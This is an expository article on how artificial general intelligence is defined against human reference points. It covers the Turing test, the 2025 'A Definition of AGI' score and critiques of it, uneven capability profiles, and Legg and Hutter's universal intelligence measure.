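# Human reference points in defining machine intelligence, and AI systems whose abilities are unlike ours

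## What it means to measure a machine against a person

Human-level artificial intelligence means a machine that does mental work about as well as people do. The more common name today is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which refers to AI with broad cognitive ability rather than a program for a single job such as playing chess. Most definitions of AGI set the required level of ability by comparison with people, but there is disagreement about which people and which tasks to use. Superintelligence is also defined by comparison with people, as AI well above the human level. The philosopher Bostrom (1997) used the word for an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", including social skills and general wisdom. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report from the AI laboratory Google DeepMind, sets a higher threshold, defining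 it as a system more capable than large organizations of humans.

One reason to compare machines with people is that employers and governments want to know which tasks a machine could take over. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed et al., 2026) adds that policymakers and the public already have some intuition about what humans can and cannot do, which makes risks easier to explain to them. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori et al., 2026) describes a system with every human cognitive capability as a historic milestone in itself, with uses from personal tutoring to scientific research.

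### Which people?

Anyone comparing a machine with a person has to pick a human reference point, meaning the person or group whose performance the machine must match. Researchers have picked very different ones. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025), which reports an older survey of experts, avoided the phrase "human-level" because it tends to provoke resistance. The survey's questions concerned a machine that could carry out most human professions "at least as well as a typical human". One expert replied that they could not say what a typical human is.

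*A Definition of AGI* (2025) uses a well-educated adult as its standard. Burnell and colleagues propose comparing machines with a representative sample of adults who have finished at least upper secondary school, reasoning that many real-world abilities develop fully only in adulthood and with formal education. The "Levels of AGI" scheme, which another Google DeepMind team published in 2023, compares machines with skilled adults. In the version that *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) reproduces, a "competent" system reaches at least the 50th percentile of those adults, an "expert" system the 90th and a "virtuoso" system the 99th.

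OpenAI's charter, quoted in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Anthony Aguirre sets a higher bar in Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?*, reserving "full" AGI for a system at or above top expert level on essentially all human cognitive tasks. He grants that no individual human has this kind of intelligence, though a large group of top experts would have it collectively.

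Whether a machine counts as above or below human level can depend on which people it is compared with. FrontierMath is a set of 300 mathematics questions, ranging from upper-undergraduate level to problems that even Fields Medal winners find challenging. For *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?*, the research group Epoch AI brought together around forty exceptional mathematics undergraduates and subject experts at MIT, split them into eight teams, and gave them four and a half hours and internet access to answer 23 questions. OpenAI's o4-mini, then the best system on the benchmark, beat the average team but did worse than the eight teams' combined score. An average adult would probably have solved none of the questions. So o4-mini was far above, somewhat above, or below human level, depending on which of these comparisons is used. Much stronger models have since replaced it, but the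 same ambiguity arises for any machine that falls between the weakest comparison group and the strongest.

*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) concludes that because people vary, "human-level intelligence" is only a "sociological comparison", not a definition. Ben Goertzel, who helped popularize the term AGI, told Musser in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, a September 2026 article, "The human level is an arbitrary point." A scale can still be useful if its reference points are arbitrary. Romero and colleagues give the example of temperature, where scientists based scales on the freezing and boiling of water because people knew them well. But people vary far more than the freezing point of water does, and Romero and colleagues object that AI researchers often compare machines with whichever humans are easy to recruit, such as graduate students, collaborators or online crowd workers. They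 propose keeping the human reference and working out how the whole world population would perform.

### Turing, Gubrud and Nilsson

The British mathematician Alan Turing wanted to avoid definitions, so *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) replaced the question "Can machines think?" with what he called the imitation game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to work out which is which, while the man tries to mislead. Turing then put a machine in the man's place and asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often. Typing hides the players' looks and voices, so only intellectual capacities count. He predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes.

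Turing also saw that the game was unfair to machines. A man who pretended to be a machine would give himself away at once by slow and inaccurate arithmetic. Similarly, a machine might fail to pass for a man even if it did something that deserves to be called thinking but "is very different from what a man does". Turing called this objection "a very strong one", but replied that if a machine can play the game well, nobody need worry about the objection.

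Winning Turing's imitation game shows that a machine has some ability, but a machine may lose because the game gives it no way to use its strengths. In one of Turing's sample dialogues, the interrogator asks for the sum of 34957 and 70764, and the respondent pauses for about thirty seconds before answering 105621. The correct answer is 105721. Whether or not Turing intended the error, a computer trying to win would need to do arithmetic slowly and sometimes get it wrong, even though arithmetic is what it does best.

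The term AGI came much later. Burnell and colleagues trace it to *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud about arms races. Shane Legg coined it independently in 2001 for a book of Goertzel's. Gubrud had in mind machines at least as complex and as fast as the human brain, able to reason with general knowledge and fit for nearly any industrial or military task "where a human intelligence would otherwise be needed". The human in this definition is a worker whom the machine could replace. Gubrud did not require the machine to copy the brain or to be conscious. He expected real systems to be "only roughly anthropomorphic" and to take unexpected forms, "bypassing human equivalence".

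In 2005, Nils Nilsson, one of the early leaders of AI research, suggested replacing Turing's test with an "employment test," in a passage that Foresight Institute's *robo habilis* reproduces. To pass, AI programs must be able to perform the jobs that humans ordinarily perform, and researchers can track progress as the fraction of those jobs that programs can perform. Nilsson's 2008 lecture slides, *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence & Cognitive Science*, give sample jobs from a list of more than 1,500, including roofer's helper, paralegal, dishwasher, and marriage and family counselor.

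*What is AGI?* (2013), from the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), recounts that Nilsson softened the requirement so that machines need only be able to automate the jobs. He did so partly because many of today's jobs will disappear, as buggy-whip making did. MIRI also doubted that any single human could pass the vocational exams for a long list of jobs. The reference point therefore shifts from one competent worker on each exam to the workforce across the whole set.

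### Capability profiles

A capability profile records a system's level on each of several abilities instead of blending them into an overall score. It therefore doesn't rely on the assumption, implicit in talk of a single human level, that a machine's abilities rise more or less together. Burnell and colleagues, for example, divide cognition into ten faculties, including perception, memory, reasoning and social cognition. They propose giving the same tasks to the machine and a sample of people, then reporting the percentage of people the machine outperforms on each faculty. A profile is uneven, or "jagged", when some of its levels are far above people's and others far below.

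A pocket calculator outdoes everyone at arithmetic and can do nothing else, which is about as uneven as a profile of abilities can be. Musser uses it to show that level of ability and generality are separate dimensions, since calculators are superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models (programs that learn from vast amounts of text to predict the next word) were barely articulate but general. Musser takes the claim that those models were general from Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google, who thinks AGI arrived with them. Other researchers in the same article disagree.

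For decades, experts overestimated what a good chess program would show about machine intelligence. MIRI quotes Allen Newell and colleagues, who thought in 1958 that whoever built one would apparently have "penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". As late as 1976, I. J. Good thought that a program of grandmaster strength would bring us "within an ace" of machine ultra-intelligence. The inference was natural, since a person who plays chess that well can also read a newspaper and plan a journey. IBM's Deep Blue could do neither, though it beat Garry Kasparov. Newell and colleagues had allowed for this possibility, adding that there might be a trick to chess, as unlike human methods as the wheel is unlike the leg.

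The unevenness is harder to see in language models because they can attempt almost anything. In The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell describes systems that beat people on advanced mathematics but sometimes fail at elementary-school problems. Researchers at Apple found that the models they tested did substantially worse on simple word problems when irrelevant remarks were added, such as that five of the kiwis somebody had picked were a bit smaller than average. Those models date from 2025 or earlier, and at least the strongest abilities have improved since. Recent AI results listed by Genewein and colleagues include a proof that the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow under an outside force, can "blow up" in finite time.

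People are uneven too. MIRI points out that any one person does most things badly or passably and stands out in only a few. But in people one skill often predicts similar skills, which Mitchell says is not true of these models. An examiner who watches a student solve a differential equation can assume that the student can add. Human exams constantly rely on such assumptions, and Ernest Davis, writing for the OECD, warns that their designers take for granted that test takers share the basic features of human intelligence. Mitchell gives the example of the bar exam, whose designers didn't have to allow for a candidate who had memorized large portions of the internet.

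The usual account of where machines are strong and weak is Moravec's paradox, which holds that what is easy for people is often hard for machines, and the reverse. The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote in 1988 that it was comparatively easy to get adult-level performance from computers on intelligence tests or at checkers, and difficult or impossible to give them a one-year-old's perception and mobility. His explanation was evolutionary. The sensory and motor parts of the brain have evolved over a billion years, so seeing and walking feel effortless. Abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, and on his account it seems hard only because people are still bad at it. Mitchell told Scientific American that as machines kept struggling to handle objects, common definitions of AGI narrowed to what a human could do at a computer with an internet connection.

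In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, published in AI as Normal Technology, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan disputes the idea that tasks easy for people are hard for machines and vice versa. He says nobody has tested it and the examples are a biased selection. AI researchers talk about tasks that are easy for people and hard for machines, like soccer, or hard for people and easy for machines, like searching the web. They rarely mention tic-tac-toe, which is easy for both, or predicting stock prices, which is hard for both. If enough tasks of these last two kinds are left out, the paradox will appear in any chart. Computer vision was a favorite example of a problem that is hard for machines until performance rose sharply around 2012.

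Narayanan makes a strong case against using the paradox to forecast what machines will be able to do. For existing machines, how hard a task is for people is still a poor guide to how hard it is for machines when the tasks are of different kinds, though it is a better guide among tasks of the same kind. Romero and colleagues cite work on additions and anagrams in which models failed more often as the problems got harder, and they argue that human and machine errors are correlated once researchers find a good measure of difficulty.

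### Two questions that are easy to run together

Arguments about AGI often mix these up:

1. Does the human yardstick misdescribe machines?
2. Do systems with profiles unlike ours matter more than human-like ones, in the sense that they could change the world more or do more harm?

("Human-like" here refers to the profile of abilities. *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* (2025) uses the word for thinking by comparable processes, and "human-level" for thinking as well as humans do. A system can have either property without the other.)

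Someone can be sure that human tests misdescribe language models and still expect nothing dramatic from the models. Mitchell is scathing about giving machines IQ tests, but she also gives a sympathetic account of the view that AI is a "normal technology", like the printing press, with large effects that develop over time. An IQ score for a calculator would be meaningless, but that doesn't mean calculators matter more than a machine that could do any office job.

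A human yardstick can also accurately measure a system whose differences from people matter a great deal. Suppose the method of Burnell and colleagues placed a machine above 99% of people in reasoning but above only 10% in social cognition. That could be an accurate description, in human terms, of a very unhuman profile. Whether such a machine would have a larger effect, good or bad, than one at the human median in everything is a separate question. An argument that it would might start from another example listed by Genewein and colleagues, AI that discovered nearly a thousand security vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, and drafted patches for them. That work doesn't require the ability to make coffee in a stranger's kitchen, which is one proposed test of AGI. An argument that the effect would be smaller would start from bottlenecks, the weak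 abilities or slow steps that limit what the strong ones can achieve. Genewein and colleagues expect any cognitive tasks that still require humans to become bottlenecks in the economy, and a machine without such gaps could take over whole jobs.

Some researchers therefore prefer the term transformative AI, defined by the size of its effect on the world rather than its likeness to people. Gubrud's paper shows that effect and likeness are only loosely connected. He measured AI by the jobs humans do, but expected machines quite unlike humans to fill them. His alarm had little to do with likeness. People limit the pace of weapons production, he wrote, because they get tired, make mistakes and go home to rest.

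## The well-educated adult as a definition and a test

The most detailed attempt to turn a human reference point into a test is *A Definition of AGI*, which Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and 32 co-authors published in October 2025. They define AGI as AI able to "match or exceed the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". Versatility is the breadth of a system's abilities, and proficiency is the level it reaches in each. They start from people because people are the only existing example of general intelligence. They also wanted a fixed definition, because the criteria for AGI tend to shift whenever a machine masters a task that once seemed to require human intelligence.

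The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, one of the co-authors, prefers this definition to economic ones in *Is AGI the right goal for AI?*. OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly considered defining AGI as AI that can generate $100 billion in profit, but iPhones have earned Apple more than that without being generally intelligent. Marcus also thinks it is a mistake to define AGI by how many jobs it displaces, because that mixes facts about wages and capital with facts about cognition. In *Do we already have AGI?*, the writer Benjamin Todd gives a different reason for drawing the line at the human level. He argues that AI with narrower abilities than ours remains a tool, while AI that could do almost everything a person can would be more like an addition to the labor force. This is a prediction about AI's effects and needs evidence about them.

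### How the test works

The test's structure comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, the leading statistical model of human cognitive abilities. Psychologists developed it through more than a century of factor analysis, a method for finding a small number of underlying variables, called factors, that could explain the correlations among scores on many tests. CHC theory has three levels. The bottom level contains dozens of narrow abilities, such as associative memory. The middle level contains broad abilities, such as fluid reasoning. Reynolds (2025) counts about sixteen of these in *From Checklists to Clusters*. The top level is the general factor, *g*, which captures the tendency of people who are good at one kind of mental test to be good at others.

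Nearly all major clinical intelligence tests now follow CHC theory, whether or not they mention it. However, as *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) points out, AI researchers had debated general intelligence largely without using research on human testing. *A Definition of AGI* draws on that research directly, and one of its authors, Kevin McGrew, helped develop the theory.

Hendrycks and his co-authors derived ten abilities from the theory and gave each a maximum of ten points. The total is the "AGI Score", and a system that reaches 100% counts as AGI. The score is not an estimate of *g*. In people, reasoning tests predict performance on other tests well, but the researchers didn't want to assume that the same holds for machines, so they gave reasoning the same weight as the other abilities.

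| Ability | Sample task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Predict what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a document | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | Solve a calculus problem | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Work out the rule behind a pattern of shapes | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | Add a number to a short list, then reverse it | 2% | 4% |
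| Long-term memory storage | Recall a short story two days later | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil in one minute | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | Recognize a shape after it has rotated | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | Transcribe speech over background noise | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | Close a row of browser tabs with a mouse | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

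Each ability is divided into narrower ones worth a few points each, with different kinds of pass marks. For arithmetic, a system earns both points by scoring more than 95% on a standard set of school word problems, provided it hasn't memorized the answers. For science, it needs the top grade in two of three subjects on Advanced Placement exams, which American high-school students take for college credit. Induction is tested with Raven's Progressive Matrices, puzzles in which the solver picks the shape that completes a pattern. A system earns no points for a score below the human median, one for a score between the median and the 90th percentile, and two for a higher score. It takes the puzzles once as pictures and once as verbal descriptions, for a maximum of four points. On the speed tasks, it has to match the average well-educated adult, and any time it spends "thinking" counts against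 it.

The rules for long-term memory storage are the strictest. In most of these tasks, the examiner presents a story, a face or a procedure, then asks about it in a new session after at least 48 hours' worth of other experiences, with external tools switched off. Most of the test consists of task descriptions rather than fixed questions, so anyone can grade a system by hand and use better benchmarks as they appear.

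The pass marks correspond to different levels of human performance, not to the abilities of any one adult. The top Advanced Placement grade often corresponds to the 80th percentile or better among people who take the exam, and full marks for induction require the 90th percentile of a human population. The harder algebra questions are at the level of a school mathematics competition, while the speed tasks require only average performance. Many college graduates would lose points. *A Definition of AGI* accepts this and explains that 100% represents a "highly proficient" person who has mastered every area of the test, rather than somebody with a degree. The paper gives no AGI Scores for people, so the share of adults who would reach 100% is unknown and may be small. GPT-5's score of 57% therefore doesn't mean that it outperforms 57% of people or has 57% of a typical person's abilities.

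### GPT-5's missing points, and newer models

GPT-5 did best on tasks that use text. It got full marks for reading, writing and mathematics, but none for long-term memory storage. In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, Khoja and Hiscott (2025) went through the missing points one ability at a time (Adam Khoja is also a co-author of the definition). On Raven's matrices, the top models scored 15 to 40 points higher when they received the puzzles as text rather than as images. Khoja and Hiscott infer that the models' errors probably came from processing the images rather than from reasoning about the puzzles. Without this breakdown by human abilities, an engineer who knew only the total score would not know which of the two to fix.

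They found that GPT-5 also made up answers to more than 30% of the questions on SimpleQA, a factual quiz, where the test allows less than 5%. They expected ordinary engineering to close most of the gaps, including this one. The exception was memory storage, which they thought would take a breakthrough comparable to the first reasoning models of 2024. Khoja gave a 50% chance that a publicly released model would score above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. He later added a note to the article saying that newer models had made him more confident in this forecast.

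There seem to be no official scores for 2026 models, as the project's website listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5 in August 2026. Todd guesses that GPT-5.4 would do better than GPT-5, especially on memory, if it ran in an "agentic harness", meaning software that lets a model use tools and work through many steps. But he doubts it would reach 100%, and suspects that even 100% would not be enough for AGI because some abilities are hard to benchmark.

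One recent result suggests how the AGI Score's weights could hide a failure. The ability to infer an unstated rule from feedback, and drop it when the rule changes, is worth one point out of 100. *A Definition of AGI* relates this ability to ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark in which test takers must work things out without instructions. When the benchmark launched in March 2026, Harvey (2026), in *Every AI Model Fails This New Intelligence Test*, reported scores below 1% for GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude 4.6, and 100% for people. Newer models may well have improved on that. Still, if the AGI Score had used ARC-AGI-3 to measure this ability, almost the largest possible gap would have lowered those models' scores by at most one point.

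### What the score cannot register

GPT-5 scored the full ten points in mathematics. One of the harder calculus questions is to find the value of *k* that makes the integral of *kxe*⁻²ˣ from zero to infinity equal 1 (the answer is 4). A system that can reliably solve problems like this, and the easier ones in the other branches, gets all ten points. The system behind the Navier–Stokes proof described earlier would get the same score. Other parts of the test also give no credit for ability above a certain level. Mastery of physics, chemistry and biology earns no more than mastery of any two of them, and a system that reads a thousand times faster than a person gets the same single point for reading speed as one that reads slightly faster.

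The test has no items for abilities that people lack, such as working as hundreds of coordinated copies or instantly passing everything one copy has learned to another. Fluency in dozens of languages also earns no credit, because the test's examples are in English.

These limits are reasonable for the paper's purpose, which is to test whether a system has reached a certain level in every ability, not how far it exceeds that level. The paper describes current AI as narrower than well-educated people overall but "far smarter on some specific tasks", and it warns that the score does not directly predict automation or economic effects. The limits become a problem if a government or an investor reads the score as a measure of how powerful AI has become. For example, the mathematics score could not have risen since GPT-5, although AI's mathematical ability has improved enormously.

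A high total can also hide a complete failure in one ability. The paper gives the example of a system with a 90% AGI Score that gets full marks on nine abilities and zero on long-term memory storage, and describes it as functionally impaired by a form of amnesia. A system that scores 90% on each of the ten abilities has the same total, but it remembers most of what it learns and is slightly below the required level at everything.

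The two systems tie because the AGI Score is an arithmetic mean, the sum of the ten ability scores divided by ten. A geometric mean is the tenth root of their product, so a single zero makes the result zero. The even system would still score 90% under a geometric mean, but the amnesic one would score 0%.

### A score that penalizes unevenness

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects to the arithmetic mean because it lets strengths compensate for weaknesses. The proposed replacement uses the generalized mean, a family of averages that includes both of the methods above:

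M(p) = [(s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + s₁₀ᵖ) / 10]^(1/p)

Here s₁ to s₁₀ are the scores on the ten abilities, and the exponent p controls how far a high score can make up for a low one. The formula gives the arithmetic mean at p = 1, the geometric mean as p approaches 0, and the harmonic mean, which low scores pull down even further, at p = −1. Fourati's "coherence score" is the average of M(p) over every value of p from −1 to 1, or the area under the curve divided by the width of that range.

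| Profile | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Geometric mean with Fourati's floor | Coherence score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on all ten abilities | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 100% on nine, 0% on one | 90% | 0% | 25% | 38% |
| GPT-5 | 58% | 0% | 16% | 24% |
| GPT-4 | 27% | 0% | 0% | 7% |

(Fourati uses a total of 58% for GPT-5, one point higher than the figure in the first table. The top two rows apply the formula to the systems from the amnesia example.)

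The fourth column differs from the third because Fourati replaces every zero with one millionth of full marks, so that a single zero doesn't make the whole geometric mean zero. The choice of this floor has a large effect on the result, and we can't determine the right floor from the system itself. The amnesic system's geometric mean would be 63% with a floor of 1% of full marks, and 6% with a floor of one trillionth.

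Whichever average one uses, a system scores 100% only if it has full marks on all ten abilities. The coherence score therefore changes how far an incomplete system appears to be from AGI, but not the definition of AGI.

Fourati argues for the stricter measure because abilities depend on each other. In people, reasoning depends on working memory and learning depends on long-term memory, and someone with an extreme deficit in one ability usually has trouble functioning. In engineered systems, too, the weakest component often limits the whole. Fourati also points to ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual reasoning puzzles, where versions of GPT-5 scored about 10% and 18%. These results are much closer to GPT-5's coherence score of 24% than to 58%.

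The match with ARC-AGI-2 is weak evidence, because percentages on two different tests need not measure the same thing. GPT-5.5 has since reached 85% on ARC-AGI-2, whereas no model with a zero for memory storage can score above 38% on coherence. The argument from dependence is better, but it is strongest for people, and *A Definition of AGI* deliberately avoids assuming that machine abilities are related as human ones are.

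Another difficulty is that the coherence score depends on where one ability ends and the next begins. GPT-5 scored zero on adaptation, the rule-switching task, but adaptation is only part of on-the-spot reasoning, where GPT-5 scored 70% in total. The coherence formula uses the reasoning total, not the zero for adaptation. In an appendix, Fourati also applies the geometric mean within each ability, which lowers GPT-5's reasoning score from 70% to 19%. If psychologists had classed adaptation as a broad ability of its own, the same model would have had a lower coherence score. The boundaries come from studies of people, and whether they suit machines is a separate statistical question.

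Fourati's measure corrects a fault, since an average that hides a total inability to form memories is a poor guide to whether a system is general. But it makes the human comparison harsher on systems with unfamiliar profiles. Every ability score is capped at 100%, so the measure registers unevenness only where a system falls short of people. A system far above people in nine abilities and incapable of the tenth would get 38%, the same as one that only just matched people in those nine and also lacked the tenth. That is defensible for measuring distance from an all-round, human-like intelligence, but the score gives little information about what the system could do. Fourati accepts that no single number can fully capture general intelligence and recommends reporting the average alongside the coherence score.

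Reynolds would instead weight the abilities by importance. With equal weights, a system that scores 90% for speed and 0% for memory storage earns nine points from the two together, as does one with those scores reversed. Reynolds thinks the first system lacks something essential to intelligence, while the second is only slow. The proposed weights draw on how strongly each ability correlates with *g* in people and on some assumptions about which abilities depend on others. In Reynolds's example, reasoning gets 14%, speed 6% and memory storage 7%.

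These weights change the scores less than one might expect. Applied to the published profile, they raise GPT-5 from 57% to about 64%, because the model is strong in the abilities that matter most to *g*. They raise the amnesic system from 90% to 93%, because memory storage counts for less. Reynolds calls the weights a starting point and would revise them once researchers have disabled individual abilities in AI systems and measured the damage. Such experiments would be a better basis for the weights than human correlations. Reynolds also proposes retesting systems after delays, which addresses the memory problem more directly.

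### Is the weakest part the limit?

*A Definition of AGI* compares a mind to an engine whose horsepower depends on its weakest components. It says several parts of today's AI are badly defective, and improving the others won't help much. Khoja and Hiscott likewise write that the full system is arguably "only as strong as its weakest link".

If that were literally true, GPT-5 would have no power at all, because it scored zero for memory storage. Yet Khoja and Hiscott also report that the best language models performed at gold-medal level in the international mathematics and informatics olympiads. An engine needs all its main parts to run, but different mental tasks use different abilities. A system can write a mathematical proof in one session without remembering last week, but it can't manage a six-month building project that way. Its weakest ability limits it only on tasks that need that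 ability. So the analogy works well for long and varied jobs, including most human jobs, and poorly for short, self-contained tasks.

The paper concedes that the total score "could be misleading" and recommends publishing the full profile with it. It also lists other limits: the test leaves out physical skills, its examples are culturally specific, its coverage of general knowledge is selective, and equal weighting is only one of many reasonable choices. Marcus is blunter about his own paper. He calls some of the decisions, such as the weights, "fairly arbitrary", warns that developers can game benchmarks, and hopes that researchers will replace the measures over time instead of treating them as a static checklist.

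### Capability contortions

*A Definition of AGI* uses the term "capability contortions" for workarounds in which a system relies on a strong ability to cover for a weak one. Its main example is the context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once, which the paper treats as working memory. Users can paste in a whole codebase or the record of earlier conversations, and the model then behaves as if it had long-term memory, although it has stored nothing. A second example is retrieval-augmented generation, where software looks up relevant documents and adds them to the question. This compensates for unreliable recall, and it can hide the model's lack of a growing store of its own experiences.

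They object that long contexts require a lot of computation, can overload the model's attention, and fail when a task involves weeks of accumulated material. These are good practical objections, but they show only that the workaround works badly, not that a workaround can never amount to the ability. If a context window could reliably hold a year of work with little computation, the objections would no longer apply. The model would still score zero on memory storage, since the test requires a new session.

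To tell the difference, Reynolds proposes testing the system three times: with all its supports, with the supports partly impaired, and with none. To impair them partly, the examiner might corrupt 30% of the documents in the system's database or cut its context window to a fifth. If performance falls by less than 20 percentage points at each step and the profile keeps its shape, the support was "compensation", an aid to something the system could already do. If performance collapses, the support was a "contortion". In an invented illustration, one system's retrieval score falls from 80% to 70% to 65%, and another's from 80% to 45% to 20%.

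Reynolds doesn't want to count human tools as contortions, because people can still function without notebooks and calculators, only less efficiently. That holds for a shopping list but not for multiplying two eight-digit numbers, which most adults can do on paper and almost none can do in their heads. Written arithmetic is therefore a contortion by Reynolds's criterion. A reader of Todd's essay raises the same difficulty for every human reference point: an expert is a far better mathematician with pencil and paper than without, and mathematical software widens the gap again. What counts as "human level" depends on which tools are allowed.

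Cutting a language model's context window is also more drastic than taking away a person's notebook. The model uses the window to hold the question and its reasoning so far, so the closer human equivalent would be impairing someone's working memory in the middle of a task.

Whether a workaround is a defect depends on why the AI is being tested. A company that wants an AI to run a six-month project should test it for the full six months with the supports it will have on the job, and should worry about any support that might fail. A researcher who wants to know whether the model itself can form memories should switch the supports off. *A Definition of AGI* takes the researcher's approach, but not consistently, because it allows search tools for questions about current affairs.

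The choice of approach could determine a current system's score. Many AI agents can write notes to a file in one session and read them in the next. In his guess about GPT-5.4, Todd counts the harness as part of the system and so credits it with memory. The test rules out "external tools", with internet search as the example, but doesn't specify whether a notes file supplied with the system is external. So one grader could award several of the ten points for memory storage and another could award none.

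### Objections from online critics

Critics on internet forums have complained that the paper has no principled rule for what counts as a contortion. For example, chain of thought, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before answering, also uses a strength in writing to make up for a weakness in logic, and GPT-5 was free to use it during the test. The best reply is that chain of thought brings in no outside information and that people work through problems in steps too. The test also penalizes the extra thinking time on the speed tasks, where it matters. This answers the objection about chain of thought, but the paper still needs a general rule.

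The same critics think the test assumes that a mind is a single unit. They imagine an AI made of four parts, each stupid alone but together as intelligent as a person. An examiner who disabled some of the parts would wrongly conclude that the AI wasn't AGI. But the test doesn't require a mind to be a single unit. Most of its items measure only what a system does, and its authors suggest that long-term memory could be an added module. An examiner could treat the four parts as one system, as long as what counts as part of the system is decided before the test begins.

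The list does test the ability to work out what one doesn't know, which other critics equate with general intelligence and say a list of existing skills misses. On-the-spot reasoning requires solving new problems, and memory storage requires learning new facts and procedures. These two abilities make up only 20 points, so a system could score 80% without either. Critics who care most about learning therefore have a good reason to look at those two scores instead of the total.

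People also disagree about whether the standard is too high or too low. Some say that any definition of general intelligence should include the average person, who would probably fail this test. Others say that a definition that includes most people is useless, since a few exceptional people do the work that changes the world. The paper's separate definition of superintelligence offers a reply to the second objection. The first is harder to answer, because the paper chose a well-educated adult as its standard and set several pass marks above what many such adults could manage.

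It is also easy to use the phrase "well-educated adult" without its test. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, examines the claim that current systems are already AGI because they outperform such an adult on many cognitive tasks. The 2025 definition doesn't support that conclusion, because it requires breadth across all ten abilities.

One forum critic asks whether every AGI would score 100% or only some would. Since the paper treats 100% as the mark of AGI, it seems to imply that every AGI would, so an alien but very capable intelligence might fail the test. That result is consistent with the paper's aim of defining human-level AI. The paper separately lists other kinds of AI that could matter strategically and might arrive before AGI, including systems able to engineer a pandemic pathogen or carry out cyberattacks on power grids.

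## Arguments over whether human intelligence is general

*A Definition of AGI* takes people as its model because they are the only known example of general intelligence. Some researchers reject that reason, arguing that people are specialists who can't see most of their own limits, so a definition based on human abilities describes something narrower than general intelligence. Whether they are right depends largely on what "general" means, and theorists have given it several fairly precise meanings.

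### Universal intelligence

In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) set out to define intelligence without using people as the reference point. IQ scores didn't suit their purpose because an IQ is a position within a group. Some machines might outperform others by many orders of magnitude, and new technology would keep changing the group. Legg and Hutter wanted an absolute scale that could apply to people, dogs, flies and chatbots. They distilled psychologists' definitions into their own, which says that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments".

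An agent here is anything that chooses actions, and an environment is whatever it acts on, such as a game. At every step the agent receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, and then acts. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and keeps the coins after a correct guess. If the coins are fair, the player should always guess one head. If they are biased, an intelligent player will notice after a while and change strategy. It seemed to them that any game, problem or test could take this form.

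An agent's universal intelligence, Υ, is a weighted sum of its results in every environment that a computer could simulate:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, μ is an environment, and V is the total reward the agent can expect there, which never exceeds 1. K(μ) is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros is simple by this standard, since a short program can print it. Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight.

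Some weighting is unavoidable because there are infinitely many environments. Legg and Hutter gave simple ones more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the facts. Most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 fits the same four numbers but gives 58 as the next. Intelligence tests reward the simpler answer, and Legg and Hutter wanted their measure to do the same.

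Suppose there were only two environments, one that takes 3 bits to describe and one that takes 10. Their weights would be 1/8 and 1/1,024. An agent that earns 0.9 in the simple environment and 0.1 in the complex one would score about 0.113. An agent with those results reversed would score about 0.013, although both agents have an unweighted average of 0.5.

Deep Blue scores very low on this scale. The rules of chess take a fairly long program to describe, so chess has little weight, and Deep Blue scores almost nothing in environments with much simpler patterns. Legg and Hutter reasoned that it would score below a crude program that only keeps a table of which actions have led to reward after each observation. They were unsure how people would score. Much of the human brain handles signals from the human senses, so they thought people might not score much higher than some learning algorithms,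 and that only experiments could settle the question.

No experiment can measure Υ exactly, because no program can compute K for every environment. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) describes the measure as only asymptotically computable, meaning that a program can get ever closer to the true value but cannot in general determine how close it is. Legg and Hutter's answer was that a definition is different from a test. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one with no pattern, and although nobody can check for every pattern, the definition still specifies what statisticians' tests are meant to detect.

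A more serious problem is that K depends on the reference machine, the idealized computer that runs the programs. Switching machines changes each K by at most a fixed number of bits, so Legg and Hutter expected the choice among simple machines to matter little for highly intelligent agents. But a few bits can change a weight a great deal. In the example above, a machine that swapped the two program lengths would also reverse the ranking of the two agents.

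Hutter later helped prove how heavily the measure depends on the choice of reference machine. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) describes an environment in which the agent's first action determines whether it receives full reward forever or none. If the reference machine gives this environment 99.9% of the total weight, every agent scores either above 0.999 or below 0.001. With a related construction, an agent that does nothing can score arbitrarily close to the maximum. Hutter's theoretical agent, AIXI, gets the highest possible score on its own reference machine but can score close to zero on another. Leike and Hutter conclude that the measure is "entirely subjective".

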